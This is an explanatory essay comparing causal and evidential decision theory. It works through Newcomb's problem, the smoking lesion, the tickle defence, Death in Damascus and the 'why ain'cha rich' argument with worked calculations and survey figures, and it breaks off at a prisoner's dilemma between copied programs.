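# Causal versus evidential decision theory, and whether the two theories judge the same thing

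## The two theories, Newcomb's problem, and the difference between acts and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. The standard answer is that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both use this rule but differ over which probabilities to use. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act it expects to have the best effects, while under EDT it should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it was going to perform. For most choices these are the same act. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes and a predictor, is the standard case in which they differ, and philosophers have argued about it in print since 1969.

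### Expected utility

To calculate an expected utility, one lists the acts open to the agent, the states the world might be in, and the outcome of each act in each state. Each outcome has a utility, a number that represents how much the agent values it.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, has the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass, and she also wants to have fun. Her utilities are:

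| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying has the higher number in both columns. In the jargon, it *dominates* studying: it is better in every state. The student concludes that she may as well not study. This is plainly a mistake, because studying changes how likely she is to pass. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it, the sums come out the other way:

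- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

The fix is to let the probability of a state vary with the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* writes this as P(S if A), the probability of state S if the agent performs act A. CDT and EDT interpret that "if" differently.

### Conditioning, intervention and causal graphs

A household barometer is enough to show the two readings. Low air pressure makes the needle drop, and low air pressure also brings storms, but the needle has no effect on the weather. A causal graph, which is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, puts this in one line:

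needle ← air pressure → storm

Suppose the pressure is low on 30% of days, and a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The needle points to "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The overall chance of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%.

Someone who walks past and sees the needle at "low" should think a storm more likely. Revising probabilities as if one had learned that something is true is called *conditioning*. The probability of s conditional on a, written P(s | a), equals P(s and a) divided by P(a), when P(a) is above zero. The needle points to "low" on 34% of days, and on 22.3% of all days it points to "low" and a storm comes, so P(storm | low) is 0.223 / 0.34, or about 66%.

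Now suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" with a finger. This is an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside and cuts its links to its own causes. The arrow from air pressure to needle disappears from the graph, because the finger now determines where the needle points. The needle's position therefore carries no information about the pressure, and the probability of a storm is still 31%. This probability is written P(storm | do(low)), where do(a) means that someone has set a rather than merely observed it.

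In the same graph, the air pressure *screens off* the needle from the storm, which means that the needle and the storm are correlated but become independent once one knows the pressure. A person who already knows the pressure from the weather service learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the needle.

### The two formulas

EDT reads the "if" as conditioning. Writing u(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that act a has in state s, the evidential expected utility of an act is

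V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. CDT uses states that the act cannot influence, and weights each by its plain probability:

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Equivalently, one can drop the states, look straight at the possible outcomes o, and ask how probable each would be if the agent set the act by intervention:

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

The letters come from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used V for an act's value as news and U for how effectively it achieves the agent's goals.

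The clause "states that the act cannot influence" does a lot of work, and the exam shows how. "Will pass" and "won't pass" are no good as states for CDT, because studying influences them. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), solved this by using what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, spells out in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent its present acts would affect, and in what way. A rough version is enough for the student. Suppose she gives 70% to "I would pass only if I studied", 20% to "I would pass either way" and 10% to "I would fail either way". Studying now does not alter which of these is true, so she can use their plain probabilities:

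- Study: 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.7 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6

These are the same figures that conditioning gave. The theories agree here because studying is evidence of passing only through its effect on passing. If students who choose to study also tend to know the material already, then P(pass | study) will be higher than P(pass | do(study)), and the two formulas will use different probabilities, though they might still favour the same act.

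In *Causal decision theories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a way to picture what do(a) means when the variable is one's own act. One imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward from there. Other versions of CDT work slightly differently, and it is not obvious that they always agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they make equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions. They agree on Newcomb's problem.

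### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and it keeps whatever it takes.

Before the agent chose, a predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. The agent knows all of this, cares only about the money, and values each dollar equally. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in the boxes.

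| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT, the agent conditions on each act in turn. If it learned that it was going to take one box, it would be 99% confident that the box was full. If it learned that it was going to take both, it would be 99% confident that the box was empty. So:

- V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
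- V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one box by a wide margin, and it would still favour one box if the predictor were much less accurate. With an accuracy of p, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. These are equal at p = 0.5005, so with these prizes EDT recommends one box whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

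For CDT, "full" and "empty" already qualify as states, because the act cannot influence them. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Then:

- U(one box) = $1,000,000 × q
- U(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever q is, so the agent does not need to settle on a value for q. The predictor's accuracy no longer affects the comparison.

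Each side can accuse the other of the student's mistake. An evidential theorist will say that she went wrong by comparing the acts column by column when the probability of each column depended on what she did. The columns' probabilities also vary with the act in Newcomb's problem, so on this view two-boxing's advantage in each column should not settle the choice. A causal theorist will answer that the student's mistake was to overlook her act's influence on the columns, and that Newcomb's problem involves no such influence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that everyone agrees the states in a decision table should be independent of the acts, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT requires causal independence.

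The two theories can disagree even without a predictor with uncanny powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a case needs an inferior act that correlates with a good state without helping to bring it about. The Prisoner's Dilemma can have this structure. Two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing is better for a prisoner whatever the partner does. But suppose the partners think alike, so that each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Conditioning on silence gives an expected sentence of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, and conditioning on confession gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 years. EDT therefore recommends silence, while CDT recommends confessing.

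### Origins, and how philosophers divide

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick presented it as a clash between two principles that most people accepted, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. He used expected utility as Richard Jeffrey had defined it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which weights outcomes by conditional probabilities. Jeffrey's book remains the classical statement of EDT.

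CDT grew out of the attempt to remove the clash between maximising expected utility and dominance. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". Whether the agent takes one box or two, the probability of "if I were to do this, the box would be full" equals the probability that the box is full, so maximising expected utility now agrees with dominance. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978.

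Its weakness is that there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, in which case the probabilities of the relevant conditionals need not add up to one. Brian Skyrms (1980) avoided such conditionals by separating the factors that the agent's act might influence from those it could not. A year later, Lewis introduced dependency hypotheses and suggested that the rival versions of CDT had more in common than people thought.

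Nozick tried the problem on friends and students and reported that "these people seem to divide almost evenly", with each half thinking the other silly (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Two large surveys of professional philosophers have since given firmer numbers. The first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, put the question to 931 philosophers at 99 departments. The second, in 2020, drew 1,785 respondents from a much wider range of departments. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 714 of them skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, which leaves 1,071 answers.

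| Who answered | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all respondents | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| 2020, comparable departments | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |
| 2020, everyone who answered the question | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.2% |

The percentages count people who accept an answer or lean towards it. Opinion hardly moved in eleven years when measured the same way. Both answers have higher percentages in the bottom row mostly because the upper two rows also count people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, under "other".

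Two-boxing leads in every row but never reaches a majority. Specialists favour it much more heavily. Among respondents in 2020 who took a side, 22.7% of decision theorists favoured one box, compared with 46.1% of everyone else. This gap is hard to interpret, because studying decision theory may lead people to two-boxing, but people already drawn to CDT may also be more likely to take up the subject.

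### Acts, policies and dispositions

So far the agent has been choosing an *act*, which is what it does at one moment of choice. The two acts in Newcomb's problem are taking one box and taking both.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. If the agent might find the opaque box either shut or open, then "Take one box if the lid is shut, and both if it is open" is one of four possible policies, because either of two acts can be assigned to each of the two situations. In the original problem the lid is always shut, so the agent faces only one situation and each policy contains only one act. This makes it easy to switch from discussing the act to discussing the policy without noticing.

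A *disposition* is a standing tendency that exists before the act, helps cause it, and is open to a predictor to read. In the version of the story in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor scans the agent's brain the night before. The scan cannot pick up the act, which has not happened yet. It picks up some condition of the brain that tends to produce one act or the other. The causal graph then has the same shape as the barometer's:

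prediction ← disposition → act

The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine the agent's payoff. Conditioning on taking one box gives the agent evidence about its own disposition, and therefore about the prediction. Intervening on the act removes the arrow from disposition to act and leaves the prediction unchanged. Intervening on the disposition itself would change both the prediction and the act.

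People can also act against their disposition. Someone with a settled tendency to one-box might still take both boxes, and would then probably leave with $1,001,000 because the predictor had made one of its rare errors.

The distinction between acts and policies may matter because the million depends on the disposition that the predictor reads. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance but still irrational to one-box later. The distinction is also the basis for the claim that asking which theory is better is ill-posed, since CDT judges single acts while EDT sometimes in effect judges the policy or disposition behind them.

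## The case for causal decision theory

Causal theorists accept that an agent disposed to one-box is more likely to find the million. But they argue that by the moment of choice, the predictor has already read the agent's disposition and either filled the opaque box or left it empty, so the agent can only decide whether to leave $1,000 behind.

### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes is that doing so pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent does not need to know what is in it. A well-meaning bystander who could see inside would want the agent to take both, whatever the bystander saw.

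Some philosophers think that the case for taking both boxes fails if the predictor is perfect, because the choice is then simply between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Howard Sobel that a perfect predictor makes no difference, because an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

An opponent might also redraw the table with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as its columns. Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or $0, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. But once the prediction has been made, the agent's act influences whether it turns out right, so these columns fail CDT's requirement, just as "will pass" did for the student. If q is the probability that the box is full, two-boxing is worth $1,000 × (1 − q) + $1,001,000 × q under CDT, which is $1,000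 more than one-boxing for any q.

The dominance argument rests on the more general idea that the value of a choice lies in what it brings about. The encyclopedia distinguishes efficacious acts, which help to produce good outcomes, from auspicious acts, which are signs of them. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes CDT as advice to improve the world you find yourself in, and EDT as advice to give yourself good news about it. Causal theorists think taking one box is the same kind of mistake as pushing a barometer's needle to "fair" to keep a storm away.

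### The smoking lesion

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem differ too much for it to settle the dispute alone, so causal theorists often turn to medical cases. The best known is the smoking lesion, which Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) calls relatively uncontroversial.

In the usual version, smoking does not cause cancer. A genetic lesion does, and the same lesion makes people more likely to smoke. The causal graph has the barometer's shape:

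smoking ← lesion → cancer

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that 80% of them smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. The lesion always causes cancer and nothing else does. Cancer is worth −100 and the pleasure of smoking is worth +1. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, and so cancer | 160 | 40 |
| No lesion | 160 | 640 |

Half of the smokers have the lesion, compared with about 5.9% of the abstainers. An agent who knows only these figures, and conditions on its own act, gets:

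- V(smoke) = 0.5 × (−100) + 1 = −49
- V(abstain) = 0.059 × (−100) = −5.9

EDT therefore recommends abstaining, by a wide margin. Under CDT the probability of the lesion stays at 20% whatever the agent does:

- U(smoke) = 0.2 × (−100) + 1 = −19
- U(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) = −20

Each pair of numbers is correct, but the pairs measure different things. The average utility of the people who actually smoke is −49. If all 1,000 people smoked, the average would be −19, because the same 200 people would get cancer and everyone would enjoy smoking. Statisticians call such distortion by a common cause "confounding", and they take care not to mistake it for an effect. In this imaginary world, a doctor who told patients to give up smoking because smokers get more cancer would deprive them of a pleasure without preventing any disease.

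*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version with a kitten, known as the toxoplasmosis problem. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent is holding a kitten, would enjoy petting it, and cannot catch the parasite by doing so. But petting the kitten is evidence of already having the parasite, so EDT can recommend not petting it.

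Lewis wrote that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news", by which he meant acting to get good news about things one cannot control. The abstainer gives up a pleasure to get better news about the lesion, but abstaining has no effect on whether the lesion is there.

### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists agree that the agent should smoke, and argue that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking too. This argument is called the tickle defence, and Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed it in the early 1980s. A rational person acts on beliefs and desires, so the lesion could make such a person smoke only by affecting those, perhaps by producing an urge. Someone who has noticed the urge already has evidence that they have the lesion, and choosing to smoke gives them no further evidence of it.

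Suppose that 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge to smoke, as do 10% of people without it. Of those who feel the urge, 87.5% smoke, compared with 12.5% of those who don't feel it. This gives the same overall smoking rates as before, 80% with the lesion and 20% without. Someone who feels the urge has a 69.2% chance of having the lesion, whether or not they smoke, so for them smoking is worth −68.2 and abstaining −69.2. Someone who feels no urge has a 2.7% chance of having the lesion, so for them smoking is worth −1.7 and abstaining −2.7. In both cases EDT now recommends smoking by a margin of one unit, the same as CDT.

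There may be no distinct urge to notice, so Eells appealed more generally to the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle". Jeffrey's version doesn't require a common cause. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that Jeffrey held that people act on the beliefs they have at the end of deliberation, when the act itself no longer gives them any new information. In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning leads an evidential agent to take both boxes, so the defence doesn't help an evidential theorist who still wants to recommend taking one box.

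Lewis granted that a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, who may act on something besides their beliefs and desires, or be unable to tell how strong those are. Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since people must weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. This seems fair, although an agent who can't meet the conditions still needs advice. Sobel also complained that even when EDT makes the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reason.

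### Whether deliberation gets the agent there

Brian Skyrms raised a problem that remains even if the agent knows its own state of mind. He modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent's probability of taking both boxes rises while that option has the higher evidential value, and falls while taking one box has the higher value.

How much the act matters as evidence depends on a gap between two probabilities:

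gap = P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes)

With the usual prizes, V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × gap − $1,000, so one-boxing has the higher V whenever the gap is above 0.001. Following Eells and Jeffrey, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do, that is, as p approaches 0 or 1.

An undecided agent starts with a large gap, so it leans towards one-boxing and p, its probability of two-boxing, falls. The gap shrinks as p falls, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts have equal value and deliberation stops. If p fell any further, two-boxing would have the higher value and p would rise again. The agent ends up, in Skyrms's words, "almost sure that one box is the way to go", but with some probability left on taking both. Only an agent who is nearly certain of two-boxing at the start settles on it. CDT rules out one-boxing altogether,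 so the two theories still disagree.

Eells responded by adding an urgency to act, which ends the agent's indecision. Huttegger objects that a tendency to rush or procrastinate is not part of an agent's preferences, so the result is a new decision theory.

Huttegger's own solution lets the gap close separately, so that it keeps shrinking for as long as the agent is learning about its own inclinations, however undecided the agent is. The agent may still lean towards one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher value and the agent becomes certain that it will take both. Huttegger argues that equal values are no reason to stop thinking while the act still carries information about the box, because further thought could change those values.

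This removes Skyrms's objection, but it assumes that reflection will keep weakening the correlation. Huttegger accepts that it might not. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can find out by thinking. Such an agent does not expect to act with what Huttegger calls integrity, which means choosing purely on the basis of its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. The correlation can then survive deliberation, and the agent may one-box. This is a large exception, since a 99% accurate brain scan could easily pick up things that introspection misses.

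### Death in Damascus

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, argues that Huttegger's reconciliation also fails in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must choose between two cities and Death has probably predicted which one. Surviving is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. The evidential values are:

- V(stay) = 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | stay)
- V(flee) = 9 − 10 × P(Death in Aleppo | flee)

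These are equal when the two probabilities add up to 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, which option ranks higher depends on the difference between two conditional probabilities, and reflection reduces that difference until two-boxing ranks higher. In Death in Damascus, the ranking depends on their sum instead. Khan thinks the most plausible assumption is that reflection moves the two probabilities towards each other by equal amounts, which leaves their sum unchanged.

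If Death is 99% reliable, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1. They meet at 0.5, and the traveller becomes certain of staying. A traveller whose starting probabilities added up to less than 0.9 would become certain of fleeing. The traveller's final decision therefore depends entirely on the starting probabilities.

Khan compares this with the version of CDT that James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius defend, which favours a randomised choice with slightly less than an even chance of fleeing. (Khan puts the chance at 0.474. The payoffs and a 99% reliable Death seem to give about 0.449, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.) An evidential deliberator would reach that randomised choice only by a less direct route, and only if the two processes ran at exactly the right relative speeds.

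Khan's traveller knows everything about their own beliefs and desires, so the case is a problem for Huttegger's claim that the theories conflict only when integrity fails. It is less clear that the case supports CDT, because causal theorists disagree about what the traveller should do.

### Paying for better news

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right about managing the news but that Newcomb's problem illustrates it poorly. Functional decision theory, which evaluates the output of the agent's decision procedure, also recommends taking one box, for reasons unrelated to good news. Isaacs and Levinstein offer another example, in which a prisoner called John can pay to change a warning light.

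John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and free him if heads. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds, each with a flash of light. The flash is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later flash will be red. His captors erase his memory after he decides, so he can't tell which round he is in, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red. He now sees a red flash.

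Paying does nothing to prevent the torture. But suppose there are 2,000 prisoners in John's position, 1,000 of whom face torture. If none of them pay, they see 2,000 red flashes in total, and prisoners who face torture see 1,800 of these (90%). If they all pay whenever they can, the total rises to 2,180, and prisoners who face torture see 1,890 (86.7%). A prisoner who sees red is therefore slightly less likely to face torture on the assumption that he pays. If he cares enough about avoiding torture, EDT recommends spending the dollar, even though the same 1,000 prisoners face torture either way. Paying only adds red flashes, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture.

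The tickle defence does not help EDT, because the correlation depends on what John actually does in each round, and no earlier urge screens it off. Philosophers disagree about how to reason when one is unsure which round it is, and on one minority view paying would not improve the news. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this dispute by making one flash bright and the other dim, which gives the same 86.7% on every major view. They concede that EDT would plausibly give a different answer if it adopted Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement, under which a decision should still look best once the agent has made it. But they doubt the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

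John's case is a stronger objection to EDT than Newcomb's problem is. One-boxers at least tend to end up richer, whereas prisoners who pay are a dollar or two poorer and just as likely to face torture.

EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent gives them $1. An evidential agent knows that it would take both boxes after seeing inside, and that a reliable predictor would have expected this. By its own standards, it does better to pay the $1 and take one box without seeing inside. The encyclopedia cites a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information. Isaacs and Levinstein find this sort of case less troubling than John's, because the agent is at least preventing a later choice that it now considers bad. Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, makes a related argument about a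 student who ought to study for a test. If EDT is true, the student can sometimes make it rational not to study, and sometimes should do so.

### When the best act is to do nothing

The examples so far depend on odd correlations between acts and states. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, tries to give one that does not. A computer works well but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. Leaving the computer alone won't change how it behaves, and tinkering with it will probably make it worse. The best act is therefore one that has no influence on the outcome the owner wants.

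Vassend argues that EDT cannot accept both of these claims. In evidential terms, the first means that P(works | leave alone) equals P(works), and the second means that P(works | tinker) is lower than P(works). But P(works) is an average of these two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each act. If there is any chance of tinkering, P(works) must therefore be lower than P(works | leave alone), which contradicts the first claim. Suppose the computer has a 2/3 chance of a week without freezing if the owner leaves it alone, and a 1/3 chance if the owner tinkers. With a 10% chance of tinkering, the overall chance is about 63%, which is less than 2/3. An owner who is certain not to tinker can consistently accept both claims.

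CDT has no such difficulty, because it distinguishes the system's ordinary behaviour from its behaviour under intervention. A small model from Vassend, with numbers added for illustration, shows the difference. A hidden part is equally likely to be in either of two positions. A switch matches it 90% of the time, and the machine works exactly when they match. Left alone, the machine therefore works 90% of the time. If someone forces the switch into either position, that breaks its link to the hidden part, and the machine works only 50% of the time. Doing nothing is the option that leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

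An evidential theorist can reply that EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone. On this reply, the owner's past experience gives the probability that the computer works *if left alone*, and the overall probability is a little lower because the owner might tinker. Vassend answers that the owner can then no longer base the overall probability on how often the computer has frozen in the past, and has to mix beliefs about the computer with beliefs about their own behaviour. That doesn't seem a very serious drawback, since someone who might break their computer next week should be a little less confident that it will work then.

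Another reply is to add the owner's act to the causal graph and choose conditional probabilities that match the effects of intervening. Vassend's response to this is stronger. If EDT can use any conditional probabilities, it can copy CDT's probabilities in the smoking lesion too, and the dispute disappears without any appeal to a tickle. Evidential theorists must therefore explain where their probabilities come from. Still, the computer example shows at most that EDT misdescribes the owner's reasons, whereas in John's case EDT recommends wasting money.

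## The case for evidential decision theory

A prisoner in John's position who follows EDT wastes a dollar. Evidential theorists similarly complain that people who follow CDT end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000. One-boxers used to taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and the argument is named after that taunt.

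### The argument from riches

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who both defend forms of EDT, set the argument out in 2012. As Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, presents it, it has four steps:

1. One-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

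Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Causal theorists can accept the first two steps, which follow from the description of the problem, but they deny that the average returns show which choice is rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, notes that an act's average return is just its evidential expected utility, so anyone who assumes that rational agents maximise average return has already assumed EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Agents who follow EDT end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives them good advice.

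The causal theorist David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. In his view, they missed out on the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Wells supports this with a variant called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. A blue-eyed person who takes one box will usually get $1,000,000, and a green-eyed person who takes both will usually get $1,000. But the blue-eyed person would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, one-boxers are rich for the same sort of reason, because of some neural property rather than blue eyes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the argument from riches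 to advising people to fly First Class because First Class passengers are rich.

These analogies leave out the evidence that a choice can provide, which matters to evidential theorists. In Bluecomb, people know their own eye colour before they choose, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. But they don't know what a brain scan would find, and their choice may be the best evidence they have about it. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether that evidence should guide the choice, and Bluecomb can't settle that disagreement.

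A version with two transparent boxes is more awkward for EDT. In *Riches and Rationality*, a causal agent reminds an evidential one of a game like this. An agent who can see what is in both boxes will take both under either theory, so a good predictor will usually have left the box that could hold the million empty. Someone who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing both boxes will usually see a million. Such people end up richer than evidential agents, who would presumably give the same explanation for this as Lewis did.

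Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. He adapts a thought experiment from the free will debate, in which Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who watches Jones and steps in only if Jones is about to do something Black doesn't want. In Ahmed's version, a machine pays Jones $1,000 if he presses button O and nothing if he presses button M. A chip in Jones's brain looks for a pattern that must shortly precede any decision to press M, but doesn't guarantee one. If the chip finds the pattern, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

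Philosophers who accept Frankfurt's cases typically hold that Black's readiness to step in takes away Jones's opportunity to do whatever Black would prevent. If so, Jones had no opportunity to press M without getting the million. But nothing stopped Jones from pressing M, so Jones seems to have had an opportunity to get the million. A causal theorist can reply by denying that Frankfurt's cases remove opportunities, or by denying that Jones could have pressed M when the pattern was absent. Ahmed rejects the second reply but offers the argument only conditionally, so two-boxers who aren't committed to accepting Frankfurt's cases can ignore it.

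Lewis didn't expect his own reply to persuade anyone who favoured EDT. He asked whether a predictor could do the reverse and leave the million only for people who make the choice that EDT condemns. No predictor could, because whatever EDT says about the two choices leads to a contradiction. Suppose EDT condemns one-boxing. One-boxing is then a sign of a million and two-boxing a sign of an empty box, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all. The same problem arises if EDT condemns two-boxing. If EDT rates the choices equally, it condemns neither, so the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, which means EDT doesn't rate them equally.

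An evidential agent can therefore never be sure, when choosing, that the choice that is irrational under EDT is the one that will make the agent rich. A causal agent is in the corresponding position in every Newcomb problem. Lewis called the result a standoff because each side can consistently keep its view about the million.

### Games in which evidential agents end up poorer

Lewis's proof does not rule out a problem in which no single choice makes the agent rich, and Wells constructs one. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box but can choose whether to pay $3,000 for it. Paying is obviously foolish because it doesn't change what the box contains.

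Wells then adds a predictor and a light. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on. If it contains the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light is off. In the other two cases the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. An evidential agent who has looked at the light will assign these values:

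| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

For example, when the light is on, paying shows that the predictor expected payment, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Taking the box for free leaves a one-third chance that it holds the bill. EDT now recommends paying whether the light is on or off.

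Before looking, however, the agent values paying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000. An evidential agent who foresees this will give up $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then take the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A causal agent looks at the light and takes the box for free, for an average gain of $1,000. The same fair coin determines what is in the box for both agents, so a lack of opportunity can't explain the evidential agent's loss.

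One answer is that evidential agents would do just as well if they could bind themselves in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that causal agents do well even though they can't bind themselves either. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described any single decision problem in which evidential agents do worse than causal agents with the same opportunities. Ahmed extracts four problems from the example and argues that evidential agents do at least as well as causal ones in each. He also offers a case in which causal agents do worse with the same opportunities. The objection, as Weatherson explains it, is that the two agents start with different evidence because each knows which theory it will follow later.

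Weatherson doubts that an evidential theorist can use this reply. The two agents also start with different expectations in Newcomb's problem, where one expects a full box and the other an empty one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the original argument from riches is unfair too.

Weatherson also has an example that avoids the objection. The agent sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted the agent's strategy then guesses the coin. The payoffs to the agent are:

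| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends "up" after heads. After tails, an evidential agent says "down", expecting the demon to have foreseen this and to guess tails, which yields 44. But this strategy always reveals how the coin landed, so the agent averages 42 over the two results. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" after tails as well, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and has to guess at random, and the agent averages 127.

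Weatherson does not take this to refute EDT. If the payoff of 400 were below 60, the evidential agent would be richer on average, but that payoff is irrelevant to the choice after tails, the only choice on which the theories differ. Average wealth can therefore favour either theory because of factors that are irrelevant under both. This seems right, so evidential theorists need an argument that doesn't rely on counting winnings.

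### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The most persuasive such argument replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. In it, someone makes a perfect copy of a computer program that cares only about its own money, puts the two programs in distant simulated rooms, and gives them exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. Both programs are deterministic, so they will do the same thing unless something malfunctions.

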